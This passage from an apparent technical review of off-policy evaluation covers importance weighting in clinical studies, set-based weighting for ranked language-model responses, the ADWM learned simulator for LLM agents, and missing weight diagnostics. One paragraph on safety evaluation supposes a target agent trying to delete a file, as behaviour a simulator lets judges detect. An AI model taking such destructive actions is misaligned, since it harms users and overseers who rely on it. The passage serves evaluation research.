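At a second hospital, with 571 patients, the researchers limited extreme weights by mixing each policy with the clinicians' estimated behaviour. They chose how much to mix on separate validation patients, requiring an ESS of at least 10% and no patient with more than 10% of the weight. The estimated improvement was 0.058, but the interval, from −0.043 to 0.172, includes zero, so the result does not establish an improvement. A smaller effect was likely because the mixture is closer to what clinicians already do, but this is still the more credible result.

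A medical estimate can be unreliable even without importance weights. In the stroke study, Rhee rejected importance weights because of their low effective sample size. Rhee used fitted Q evaluation instead and estimated a highly significant improvement of 0.0101 over physicians. After Rhee adjusted the outcomes for how ill the patients were at the start, the improvement fell to 0.0025 and was no longer significant.

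### Smaller weights and learned simulators

In 2024, Bhargava and colleagues studied a setting where a model produces a ranked list of responses and people rank the same responses by preference. Weighting the whole list works badly because seven responses can appear in 5,040 orders. The researchers reduced the variance of the weights by weighting only the set of responses, which assumes that people's preferences do not depend on the order shown. If all seven responses appear, the logging and target models always produce the same set, so every weight is 1. The estimate then uses the target model's probability of putting the preferred response first.

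One experiment used 500 prompts with seven stored responses each. Phi-3 was the logging model, and mixtures of Phi-3 and Llama 3 were the targets. Weighting ordered lists always gave the largest error, while weighting sets gave the smallest whenever people compared more than two responses. The models only chose among the seven existing responses, so the experiment avoided the very uneven weights that arise when models write their own long responses.

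A learned simulator avoids importance weights, so the evaluator doesn't need to know the logging model's probabilities. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, published in June 2026, describes one called ADWM. It learns from logged runs how an environment, such as a shopping website, responds to an agent's actions. The target agent chooses an action, the simulator generates the next observation, and the agent acts again. A separate component predicts the rewards, and their average over many simulated runs is the estimate.

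ADWM replaces errors from uneven importance weights with simulation errors. It generates each observation as a whole rather than token by token, which prevents early mistakes from spreading within an observation. Its developers acknowledge that mistakes can still carry over from one step to the next. If each step had an independent 2% chance of an important error, about a third of 20-step runs would contain at least one.

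ADWM also steers its observations towards situations that fit the target agent's behaviour. In a real environment, the next observation depends on the history and the latest action, regardless of which agent chose it, so a perfect simulator would need no steering. With exact importance weights, the steering term would always equal 1, but ADWM leaves out the logging model's unknown probabilities. Its developers describe the steering as a way to keep simulations close to the logged data, but it could bias the estimate.

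For safety evaluation, a simulator has a clear advantage over reweighting a log because the target model chooses its own actions, so a judge can see it try to delete a file even if no logged agent ever did. The simulated outcome of that attempt is less certain, because the simulator has no example to learn from. An evaluator can test the simulator by running the logging model in it and comparing the results with real runs held back from training, but this doesn't test how the simulator responds to new behaviour.

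### What the studies leave out

The diagnostics in the Wordle, best-of-N and sepsis studies do not include k-hat. The closest published equivalent is Landesberg and Narayan's tail index. K-hat would not always have been reliable. In the best-of-N study at N = 256, the k-hat rule would have rejected weighted estimates whose intervals contained the truth at least 92% of the time. The 189 largest weights would typically run from about 0.001 to 256, and a Pareto fit to that range would give a k-hat well above 1. However, no weight can exceed 256, and a typical log already contains about 11 weights above 128.

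None of these three studies reports the average weight, which is a more serious omission. Computing it takes one line of code and would have revealed the missing weight in the Wordle log. Pei and colleagues rescaled their weights to average 1 before reporting the largest, so the original average is lost.

The studies also provide little evidence about rare outcomes. Game scores, correct answers and survival are common outcomes, so a few effective outputs can sometimes estimate them reasonably well. Angell and colleagues measured rare harms but reported no weight diagnostics, so none of the studies in the table shows how well any diagnostic predicts the error in an estimated rare harm rate. Angell and colleagues could test this by comparing each request's harmful ESS with the error in its estimate, at least for harms common enough to appear in their direct samples.
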